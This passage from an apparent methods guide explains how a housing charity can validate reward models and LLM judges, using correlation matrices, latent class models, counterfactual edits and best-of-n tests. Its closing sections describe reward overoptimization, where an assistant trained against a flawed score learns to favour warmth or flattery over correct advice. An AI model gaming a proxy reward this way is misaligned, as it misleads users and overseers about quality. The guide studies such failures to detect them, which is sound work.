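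Responsiveness is the trait closest to helpfulness. On this trait, self-reports agreed much better with LLM judges than with people, so anyone who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have thought it worked. Contreras tested whether one shared trait could explain the correlations among self-reports, LLM judges' ratings and people's ratings. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two, $0.53 \times 0.59 \approx 0.31$, but it was 0.18. The gap suggests that the judges and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack, though with only 25 models it could be due to chance.

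The methods differed more clearly on verbosity. The judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with the replies' word counts, while people's correlated 0.44, so the judges seem to have relied more on length. The trait was supposed to cover unrequested extras, which a long reply may not contain.

### Separating traits from methods by factor analysis

Campbell and Fiske read their matrices by eye. Later psychologists estimated the contributions of traits and methods directly, using the model

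$$X_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}\,T_t + \gamma_{tm}\,M_m + e_{tm}.$$

The loadings $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\gamma_{tm}$ measure how strongly each score depends on its trait and its method, respectively. They were all 0.6 in the invented case, but a researcher with real data has to estimate them. In this version, traits may correlate with other traits and methods with other methods. With three traits and three methods, there are 33 quantities to estimate: 18 loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods. The nine scores have 45 variances and covariances, 12 more than the number of quantities to estimate.

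Yet the charity's matrix would not be enough, because two quite different accounts reproduce every figure in it exactly.

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to the trait | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Share due to the method | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share due to noise | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.23 |

The ambiguity comes from the correlations of 0.11 between scores that share neither trait nor method. In the first account, they arise because helpful replies tend to be accurate and agreeable. In the second, the traits are unrelated and all three methods share a bias. Both accounts, and many others in between, fit perfectly, so goodness of fit can't distinguish them. Loadings in real data are rarely all equal, but when they are nearly equal, chance variation in the sample can determine which account fits best.

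Marsh and colleagues report that this model often fails, even on data simulated to fit it. The estimation sometimes doesn't converge, and sometimes it gives negative variances, which are impossible. Researchers have tried simpler versions that forbid correlations between methods, drop one method, or treat method effects as correlated errors. These are easier to estimate, but each makes an assumption about method variance, which is what the researcher wanted to measure. Experts disagree about which version to use.

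Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several questions and use a simpler model to remove the noise. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's rules to the corrected correlations and test each one for significance. The charity could ask users three different questions about helpfulness and three about accuracy. It would get corrected figures like the 0.50 and 0.65 above, with margins of error, without having to estimate trait and method factors. The approach doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

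Marsh and colleagues also advise against assuming that method variance is always a nuisance. Tenants as a group may rate replies differently from experts because they know things about their own lives that experts don't. A charity that strips out everything peculiar to tenants' ratings might remove some of its best evidence of what tenants want.

### Accuracy and helpfulness ought to go together

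One objection to Campbell and Fiske's rules is that they can reject a valid measure. Accurate advice usually helps more than inaccurate advice, so a high correlation between helpfulness and accuracy scores may only reflect that fact. The objection is strongest against the rule that compares 0.36 with 0.47. If helpfulness and accuracy truly correlated 0.9, the scores could pass only if method variance were less than a tenth of trait variance, and hardly any ratings would meet that standard.

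Campbell and Fiske expect related traits to correlate between methods as well as within them. If users' helpfulness ratings correlate with experts' accuracy marks almost as closely as with experts' helpfulness marks, the two traits may really be closely related. If the correlation appears only among scores from the same raters, a halo effect is more likely. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 comes from people who rated both attributes, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

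Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that ought to be unrelated. To help decide between the two accounts of its matrix, the charity could add formality, assuming that formal and informal replies help tenants equally often. Users' formality ratings should be uncorrelated with the experts' helpfulness marks if the methods share no bias, but the correlation should be about 0.11 if they share the bias in the second account. With 300 replies, the margin of error would be about as large as that difference, so the charity would need perhaps 1,000.

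Even then, the charity would have shown only that helpfulness differs from the other traits it measured. Campbell and Fiske compare showing that a trait differs from all others to proving that something doesn't exist. The charity should therefore choose rival traits that a bad reward model could plausibly have learned. It should also include enough replies whose helpfulness and accuracy differ, such as a correct explanation of the notice rule sent to a tenant who already knows it and has decided to pay.

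## Estimating error from agreement alone

The charity's matrix showed that tenants, experts and an LLM judge agree about helpfulness to some extent, but not which is most accurate. Three imperfect measures can be enough to work that out without any right answers, provided their errors are unrelated.

### Three measures and one unknown

Suppose the charity scores 300 replies in three ways, using experienced advisers, an LLM judge and its reward model. With every score scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, write

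$$X_i = \lambda_i\,T + e_i,$$

where $T$ is how well the reply serves the tenant's informed wishes and $e_i$ is error unrelated to $T$. The charity wants to know $\lambda_i$, the correlation between measure $i$ and $T$, but it can't compute this directly because it never observes $T$. If the errors are also unrelated to each other, two measures can correlate only because both depend on $T$:

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2, \qquad r_{13} = \lambda_1\lambda_3, \qquad r_{23} = \lambda_2\lambda_3.$$

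Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ and leaves $\lambda_1^2$, so

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

Suppose the advisers' marks correlate 0.56 with the judge's scores and 0.48 with the reward model's, and the judge's scores correlate 0.42 with the reward model's (all invented figures). The advisers' accuracy is then $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42} = 0.8$. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the judge and 0.6 for the reward model.

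Accuracies of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would produce the same three correlations. The charity therefore has to assume that its measures tend to score helpful replies higher than unhelpful ones.

### When two measures share an error

Suppose the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to formal legal prose, which raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.72. The error estimates change greatly, even though none of the three measures has become more or less accurate.

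| Measure | True correlation with $T$ | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' marks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| LLM judge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Reward model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The best measure now looks like the worst, so the charity might stop paying its advisers to mark replies. It couldn't detect the error from the data, because estimating the three unknowns uses all three correlations and leaves none to check the assumption.

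A fourth measure provides a partial check. With independent errors, the six correlations must satisfy

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}.$$

If the charity adds thumbs-up ratings with an accuracy of 0.5 and independent errors, the first two products are both 0.168 and the third is 0.288. The mismatch shows that some errors are linked, but two explanations fit all six correlations exactly. Either the judge and the reward model share an error and the advisers are the most accurate, or the advisers and the thumbs-up ratings share an error and the judge is the most accurate. The same ambiguity arises in medical statistics. According to *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016), Albert and Dodd showed that models with different assumptions about which errors are linked can fit equally well but give different accuracies.

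Nutrition researchers call the three-measure formula the method of triads, and use it because nobody can observe what people eat over months. *Development and Validation of Vitamin D- Food Frequency Questionnaire for Moroccan Women* compared a questionnaire with a seven-day food record and a blood test. The questionnaire correlated 0.64 with the food record and 0.46 with the blood test, and those two correlated 0.36 with each other, so the formula gives the questionnaire an accuracy of 0.90. But the questionnaire and the food record both rely on what the women reported, and someone who overstates how much fish she eats may do so in both. If such misreporting accounted for 0.20 of the 0.64 correlation, the questionnaire's accuracy would be 0.75.

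The formula can also give an accuracy above 1, which is impossible. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, the estimate for vitamin B12 was 1.10, which the researchers set to 1. They treated the formula's estimates as upper limits and the plain correlation with the blood test, 0.33 for B12, as the lower limit. The charity could report a similar range, with its least related measure in place of the blood test.

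### Yes-or-no judgments

The same reasoning works when raters only say whether a reply is helpful. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) analyses a simple case in which each rater is equally likely to err in either direction. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, let $\theta_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses. Two raters with independent errors then agree with probability

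$$\frac{1 + \theta_i\theta_j}{2}.$$

Suppose two staff members agree on 74 percent of replies (an invented figure). From this we can infer only that $\theta_1\theta_2 = 0.48$. One could be right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, or both could be right about 85 percent of the time. If a third staff member agrees with the first on 70 percent of replies and with the second on 65 percent, we can work out how often each is right. The products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so $\theta_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30} = 0.8$ and the first staff member is right 90 percent of the time. The other two are right 80 and 75 percent of the time. As before, reversing every rater's judgments gives the same agreement rates, so the method also requires the raters to be better than chance on average.

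Real raters often err more in one direction. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed for this in a model of errors in patient records. Each rater has a separate error rate for each true answer, and raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to better raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle. With three raters and two possible answers, the model has seven unknowns: six error rates and the share of replies that are truly helpful. The eight possible vote patterns have seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the unknowns.

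Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests. They apply both tests to two populations in which different shares of people have the disease. Each population provides three independent frequencies, so there are six in total to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent.

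Hui and Walter's example compares the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district study and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The method estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine 3.1 percent. The sanatorium researchers had tested 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, and among them Mantoux missed 3.0 percent and Tine 3.3 percent. The estimates are close to these rates, but the comparison checks only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests don't obviously qualify.

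The charity could treat messages about repairs and messages about evictions as its two populations. But eviction cases are harder, so the assistant probably gives fewer helpful replies and the judges probably make more mistakes, which would violate the requirement that error rates be equal in both populations. Difficulty also links the judges' errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the same problem in medicine, where several tests may miss the same mild case. These methods are called latent class models because the true answer is a hidden category. Statisticians are still working on versions that allow linked errors, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated one under several patterns of dependence in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

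### Whether LLM judges err independently

LLM judges are cheap enough for the charity to use as many as it likes, but their value as a group depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. The simplest way to form a panel, or jury, is to ask one judge several times and take the majority vote. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited such juries on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

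Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that is wrong more often than right shouldn't benefit from extra votes, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 percent. The audit's predictions across all its single-model juries are more informative. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the measured correlation.

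Correlated votes also mislead latent class models. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each answer to a set of reasoning questions ten times, and compared the results with human labels. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, a latent class model that assumed independent votes underestimated the judge's total error. Its 95 percent intervals for how often the judge accepted a wrong answer never contained the true rate. A version that also estimates the correlation did much better, with intervals that contained the true rate 90 percent of the time on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This version generally needs at least five votes per item, and without labels it has to assume that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

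Using different models helps less than one might hope. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. However many similar judges the charity added, the figure could not exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent on these questions and a simple majority vote 72.0. Kohli estimates that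 panels of ten people are worth between 4 and 6 independent votes.

Newer models are more accurate, but they may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Together, the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels in the benchmark, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, judges with 92 percent measured accuracy and otherwise independent errors would still show a correlation of about 0.43. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises the related possibility that judges share errors because the rubric's wording clearly supports one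 answer and the human label is different.

A more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, and the resulting panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models above. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

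Shared errors can also make a comparison between two assistants look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that a test treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 28 percent of samples where a test based on pairs did not. In two other categories, this happened at most 2 percent of the time. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

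### When several ratings are reasonable

Latent class models assume that every reply has one true label. When the tenant already knows the notice rule, a staff member might consider both "helpful" and "not helpful" defensible ratings of a reply that explains it. The model would still treat one label as true and count the other as an error.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In an invented example, 20 percent of staff accept only "helpful" for a reply, 20 percent accept only "not helpful", and 60 percent accept either. If the staff have to choose one label and those who accept either all give the reply the benefit of the doubt, 80 percent will call it helpful. If those who accept either are all strict, only 20 percent will. The majority label would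 change without anyone changing their opinion of the reply.

An LLM judge may resolve such cases differently from people. It can then score badly against their forced choices even though it agrees with them about which ratings are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual validation performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity differs from helpfulness, but the charity can easily add a "both are reasonable" option to its rating form.

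### The shared trait may be persuasiveness

Even if the charity has good reason to think its measures' remaining errors are independent, it still has to decide what $T$ is. The formula uses only correlations, so $T$ is whatever the measures have in common. The advisers, the LLM judge and the reward model might all give high marks to a confident, well-argued reply, whether or not it serves the tenant. The advisers' accuracy of 0.8 would then be the correlation between their marks and persuasiveness. If persuasiveness correlated at 0.3 with informed wishes, and the advisers' marks were related to those wishes only through persuasiveness, the marks would correlate at only $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ with the wishes the charity wants to measure.

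Some newer methods are meant to separate quality from other things that judges share. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, one of which is quality. They usually assume that quality is the factor that causes the strongest shared variation. This seems to work well for some tasks. On Yelp reviews, one version of CARE had an average error of 0.69, against 1.09 for averaging the judges. On HelpSteer2, the same version did slightly worse than averaging, with 1.00 against 0.98.

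The difficulty goes deeper than any one method. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider judges whose scores depend on quality $q$ and a nuisance $c$, such as length:

$$x = uq + vc.$$

Here $x$ lists the judges' scores, and $u$ and $v$ describe how strongly each judge responds to $q$ and $c$. Shin and Sala prove that if $q$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed, and $u$ and $v$ are equally long and at right angles, nobody can tell from the scores which direction is quality. Even unlimited data would not help, because swapping $u$ and $v$, or rotating them together, does not change the distribution of scores.

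The charity therefore needs information from outside the scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of items rated by people as one option. The charity could check whether the trait its measures share predicts the informed verdicts of the 200 tenants it follows up. This would work only if persuasive writing did not sway those verdicts too, so the adviser should explain the law without repeating the reply's arguments. Shin and Sala's solution is to alter a reply's length or style while keeping its quality the same, then see how the judges' scores change.

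## Changing one feature at a time to see what moves the score

The trait that the charity's measures share could be helpfulness or persuasiveness. Correlations can't show which, because helpful replies are often persuasive too. But the charity can test whether a feature affects the score by changing only that feature of a reply and scoring it again.

### Validity as cause and effect

Such experiments fit the causal account of validity, which requires the attribute to exist and to cause differences in the scores. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed this account as a simpler alternative to existing theory.

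The causal account and the network view can lead to different conclusions when two attributes usually occur together. Suppose the helpful replies in the charity's records are nearly always the long ones, and the reward model only counts words. Its scores would correlate with experts' marks, informed verdicts and most other things that go with helpfulness, so it would fit much of the network. On the causal account it is invalid, because making a reply more helpful without making it longer would leave the score unchanged. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes. The network view also allows experiments, as one kind of evidence among several. For example, the charity could test whether length affects the score among replies with the same information, since its network implies that it won't.

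The two sides also disagree about what can be valid. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) explains that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the measuring instrument, whereas the psychologist Samuel Messick treated it as a property of the inferences people draw from the scores.

An experiment can show that a wrong deadline lowers the score, but not that a single attribute called helpfulness exists. The reward model might respond separately to accuracy, relevance and clarity, with no single attribute underlying all three. The charity can still use experiments to establish narrower claims, for example that the score depends on whether the legal advice is right.

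### Comparing groups that already differ

The comparison of churchgoers with non-attenders, mentioned earlier, is a known-groups test. The researcher finds groups that ought to differ on the attribute and checks whether their scores differ. If $W$ is 1 for replies that explain the notice rule and 0 for replies that don't, the test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. It is cheap because the charity already has both kinds of reply.

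The weakness is that the groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose the reward model ignores legal information and adds one point to any reply over 150 words. If 80 percent of the replies that explain the rule are that long, and only 30 percent of the others are (invented figures), the groups' average scores will differ by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ points. The test would suggest that the model rewards legal information. Scoring more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Differences in length can also hide a real effect, since a model that rewards legal information but penalises length might give both groups the same average.

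Matching the groups on length is an obvious fix, but it is easy to get wrong. RewardBench was designed to stop reward models from scoring higher by favouring long replies. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter reply is now right for 59.7 percent of its pairs, so a model can score higher by favouring short ones. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, pairs replies in three styles, and a system that uses only surface form gets 54.7 percent of its pairs right, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

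What the charity wants to know is how the score would change if the same reply gained or lost the explanation and nothing else changed:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(Y_1) - R(Y_0)].$$

Here $Y_1$ is a reply with the explanation, and $Y_0$ is the same reply without it. Ordinary records don't contain such pairs, so someone has to write them.

### One reply in three versions

The charity starts with a good reply and writes two altered versions, one with a change that matters to the tenant and one with a change that doesn't.

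| Version of the reply | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Original, which gives the correct notice period of three months | 2.1 |
| Same reply, with "three months" changed to "one month" | 1.9 |
| Same advice as the original, in a warmer tone | 2.6 |

The wrong deadline lowers the reply's score by 0.2 points, and the warmer tone raises it by 0.5. If the effects are additive, a warm reply with the wrong deadline would score 2.4, more than the correct original. Training on this reward model could therefore teach the assistant to prioritize a warm tone over a correct deadline.

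Before scoring anything, the charity needs people to confirm how each change affects helpfulness. It can show each pair of replies to three people in random order, without saying which is the original, and ask which would help this tenant more or whether they are equally helpful. A warmer tone may not matter to a tenant who wants a letter drafted, but it may really help one who is frightened of losing the flat, so for that tenant it shouldn't be used as a control that is expected to leave the score unchanged.

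After repeating this with many replies, the charity can calculate two rates. Let $t$ be the smallest change in score that it will count as a change. Then

$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\text{changes that matter and move the score by more than } t}{\text{changes that matter}},$$

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{changes that don't matter and move it by at most } t}{\text{changes that don't matter}}.$$

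The charity should count a change in the score only if it goes in the direction that people confirmed. Otherwise, a model that gave higher scores to wrong deadlines would look responsive.

Neither rate means much alone. A model that gives every reply the same score has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while one whose score jumps at any edit could have a stability of 0 and a responsiveness of 1. Averaging the rates would hide this difference, because both models would get 0.5. Both rates also depend on $t$. In the table, a $t$ of 0.1 would count the wrong deadline as a response, but it would also count many trivial rewordings as changes. To compare two models fairly, the charity can set each model's $t$ so that its stability is about 0.9, and then see which is more responsive.

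### How seven LLM judges did

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a test of this kind on seven LLM judges in four domains. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, the evidence might support the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin". One edit extends the claim to all basins, and another replaces "may" with "substantially and consistently".

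One AI model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then labelled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The judges came from other model families, which matters because a judge might share the blind spots of a model that decided which edits count. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most of the annotators agreed with its intended effect, and kept a type of edit only if pairs of annotators agreed on it at least 75 percent of the time. This left 246 edits that change the claim and 96 that don't.

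| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which the result held | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
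| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Using a more formal register | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Adding a clause that restates something | No | Excluded |
| Padding the sentence | No | Excluded |

On average, the judges had a stability of 0.945 and a responsiveness of 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They were more responsive to changes that made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than to changes that made it more certain (0.262). This was true of every judge, although for one the difference was only 0.003.

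Responsiveness ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of that range comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and chose a cut-off that kept stability at 0.90 or above, but some judges' grades clustered on a few values, which left few usable cut-offs. The two least responsive judges both had a stability of 0.979 and might have caught more changes at a stability nearer 0.90. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

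The stability figure of 0.945 is also limited to changes in formatting, register and word order, because the annotators couldn't agree on the two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence. It doesn't show how stable these judges are when someone pads a reply.

Housing advice depends on the same small qualifiers as scientific claims, although overclaiming is a different quality from helpfulness. Suppose the correct advice is "you can usually refuse the increase if you rent month to month". Without the condition, a tenant with a fixed-term contract might refuse an increase they have to pay. The seven judges changed their verdicts for fewer than four in ten removed conditions, so the charity should test any LLM judge on such edits before using it to mark legal advice.

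### The same reply to a different message

The charity can also keep the reply the same and change the tenant's message. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with reward models, rescoring each reply in HelpSteer2's validation set with each of four other prompts chosen at random. For the six main reward models they studied, replies scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four others in 88 to 99 percent of cases, where guessing would give 20 percent. On average, a wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

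Rewording the right prompt had little effect, as it should. When the researchers reworded it three ways, the variation between wordings made up at most 5 percent of the total variation in each model's scores. When they replaced every reply with the same polite message that answered nothing, the original prompt won only 19 to 21 percent of the time, so the original prompts' higher scores depended on the replies.

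This is good evidence that the scores depend on whether a reply fits its prompt, but the test is easy. A model could pass it by matching topics alone, since advice about rent clearly doesn't answer a question about a leaking tap. On a separate test of picking out helpful replies from a large pool, the model with the largest wrong-prompt penalty scored slightly below the best model. Technical mistakes can also distort the result. For four of the five main models that use an end-of-text marker, leaving it out reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations.

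A harder version would test the charity's definition directly. The charity can score the explanation of the notice rule and the plain letter as responses to each of two messages. In the first, the tenant asks for a letter accepting the increase. In the second, the tenant also says that they know about the three months' notice and want to accept anyway.

| Reply | Tenant doesn't mention the rule | Tenant knows the rule and wants to accept |
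|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the rule, with an offer to write the letter | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Plain letter | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Explanation minus letter | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The charity's reward model learned from pairs of replies to the same message, so only the gap between the two replies' scores is informative. In these invented figures, the gap falls by $1.1 - (-0.3) = 1.4$ points under the second message, as the definition predicts, so the explanation's higher score there isn't a failure. The replies are word for word the same in both columns, so length, polish or legal language alone would add the same amount in each and can't explain the fall. The model must be responding to how the reply fits what the tenant knows and wants.

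### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Controlled edits test features that someone has already thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for other features by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or another short piece of text, and each model's vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

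Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens differently. One put "LOVE" at the top and mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. The word "homosexuals" appeared among the code fragments, with the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected replies that developers use to teach models to be harmless, so reward models learn to give those names low scores. They also found that reward models tend to overvalue common words, and that those built on the same language model rank tokens more similarly.

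These results are more useful for suggesting problems than for confirming them. Two tokens differ in meaning, grammar and how common they are, so, as in a known-groups test, it is hard to tell which difference changed the score. Reward models are also trained on few one-word replies and may score longer replies differently, although the paper did find similar biases and asymmetries in sequences of several tokens.

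The charity could then take messages in which a man mentions his wife, change "wife" to "husband" in both the messages and the replies, and check that the gaps between the replies' scores stay the same. It could also ask how many months' notice the landlord must give and have the reward model score every answer from 1 to 24. If 3, the correct answer, doesn't score highest, the charity can't rely on the reward model to check deadlines.

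### When an edit changes more than one thing

A critic can object that no edit changes only one feature. "One month" is shorter than "three months" and may be a more common phrase. A warmer reply also contains more words. The problem is worse when a language model writes the edits, because it tends to tidy up the rest of the text too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the resulting error can be. The researchers took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that vowel openings became consonant openings and the reverse. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6, while GPT-4o's version, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. This would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o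 rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

Their remedy is to compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. Suppose the feature truly changes the score by $\delta$, and rewriting adds a side effect $b$ whichever way it goes. For a reply that starts with the feature, the two comparisons give

$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = \delta - b,$$
$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = (\delta + b) - b = \delta.$$

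In the example, $\delta$ is 0 and $b$ is 2. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from known groups and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimates from double rewrites stayed close to it.

For some widely used reward models, comparing existing long and short replies suggested that length had a large effect on scores, but double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the supposed bias towards length may come from how people measured it. One developer had revised a reward model to remove several biases, including length. The new estimates suggest that the revision reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and may have made the model penalise complexity.

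Double rewriting works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Changing the warmth of a reply breaks the first requirement, because adding warmth lengthens the reply and removing it shortens the reply. The estimate would then combine the effects of warmth and the extra words.

The charity might try padding the plain version to the same length, but neutral padding is hard to write. Chen and colleagues' model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of annotators judged that the claim had changed in 67.4 percent. Three rounds of better instructions didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9 percent. Even then, one annotator counted a more precise description as a change to the claim, and the other two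 almost never did. Chen and colleagues left these edits out of their results, and the charity should do the same with any edit whose effect people can't agree on.

The charity can estimate how much the side effects of inserting a wrong deadline could change the score by making harmless edits of the same size. Suppose it replaces one word with a synonym in each of 100 replies, and 95 of the scores move by less than 0.1. If wrong deadlines lower the score by 0.6 on average (all figures are invented), the side effects of swapping a word are very unlikely to explain the fall. The charity can also introduce the same error in several ways, such as by writing the period in figures, giving a calendar date or changing the date from which the notice runs. Each method has different side effects, so if they all lower the score by a similar amount, the error is probably the cause.

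The charity should edit things it can name and check, such as the deadline or whether the tenant already knows the rule, and let people decide which version helps more. The method fails if the charity asks a language model to make a reply "more helpful". Reber and colleagues point out that the wording of such an instruction defines the feature under test, so adding "providing additional relevant information" would define a different one. The charity would then be measuring how well its reward model agrees with the rewriting model's interpretation of "helpful".

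## Testing whether the measure survives being optimised

### When scores start to count

In 1983 Bartlett compared scores from the same measure of job performance, collected once for research and again for staff appraisal. Gottfredson reports that the two sets were sometimes uncorrelated. In those cases, an employer who had validated the research scores would have had no evidence about the scores that affected people's careers.

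Gottfredson calls the general problem "susceptibility to compromise", meaning how easily extended use can damage a measure's reliability or validity. Raters may grow careless or lenient, and people who learn the test questions in advance can prepare for them. Another cause is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is assessing them. A supervisor has little reason to inflate ratings that only a researcher will read, but may well do so when a colleague's promotion depends on them.

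A reward model is a fixed program, but the replies it scores change during training. The charity has tested its reward model on ordinary replies and on edited versions of them. Training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in those tests. Overoptimization happens when developers raise a score so far that it stops tracking the quality they wanted. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law.

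### Picking the best of 100 replies

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n selection, which needs no training. The assistant writes $n$ replies to one message, the reward model scores them, and the tenant sees only the highest-scoring reply. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best of 100 averages about 2.51.

Optimising the score affects other qualities according to their correlation with it. In the earlier example, model $A$ correlated 0.7 with true helpfulness and did not correlate with flattery, while model $B$ correlated 0.5 with helpfulness and 0.6 with flattery. If everything is normally distributed, each quality rises by its correlation times 2.51.

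| Average rise from picking the best of 100 | Using model $A$ | Using model $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own score | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| True helpfulness | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| Flattery | 0 | 1.50 |
| Tenant's rating | 1.05 | 1.50 |

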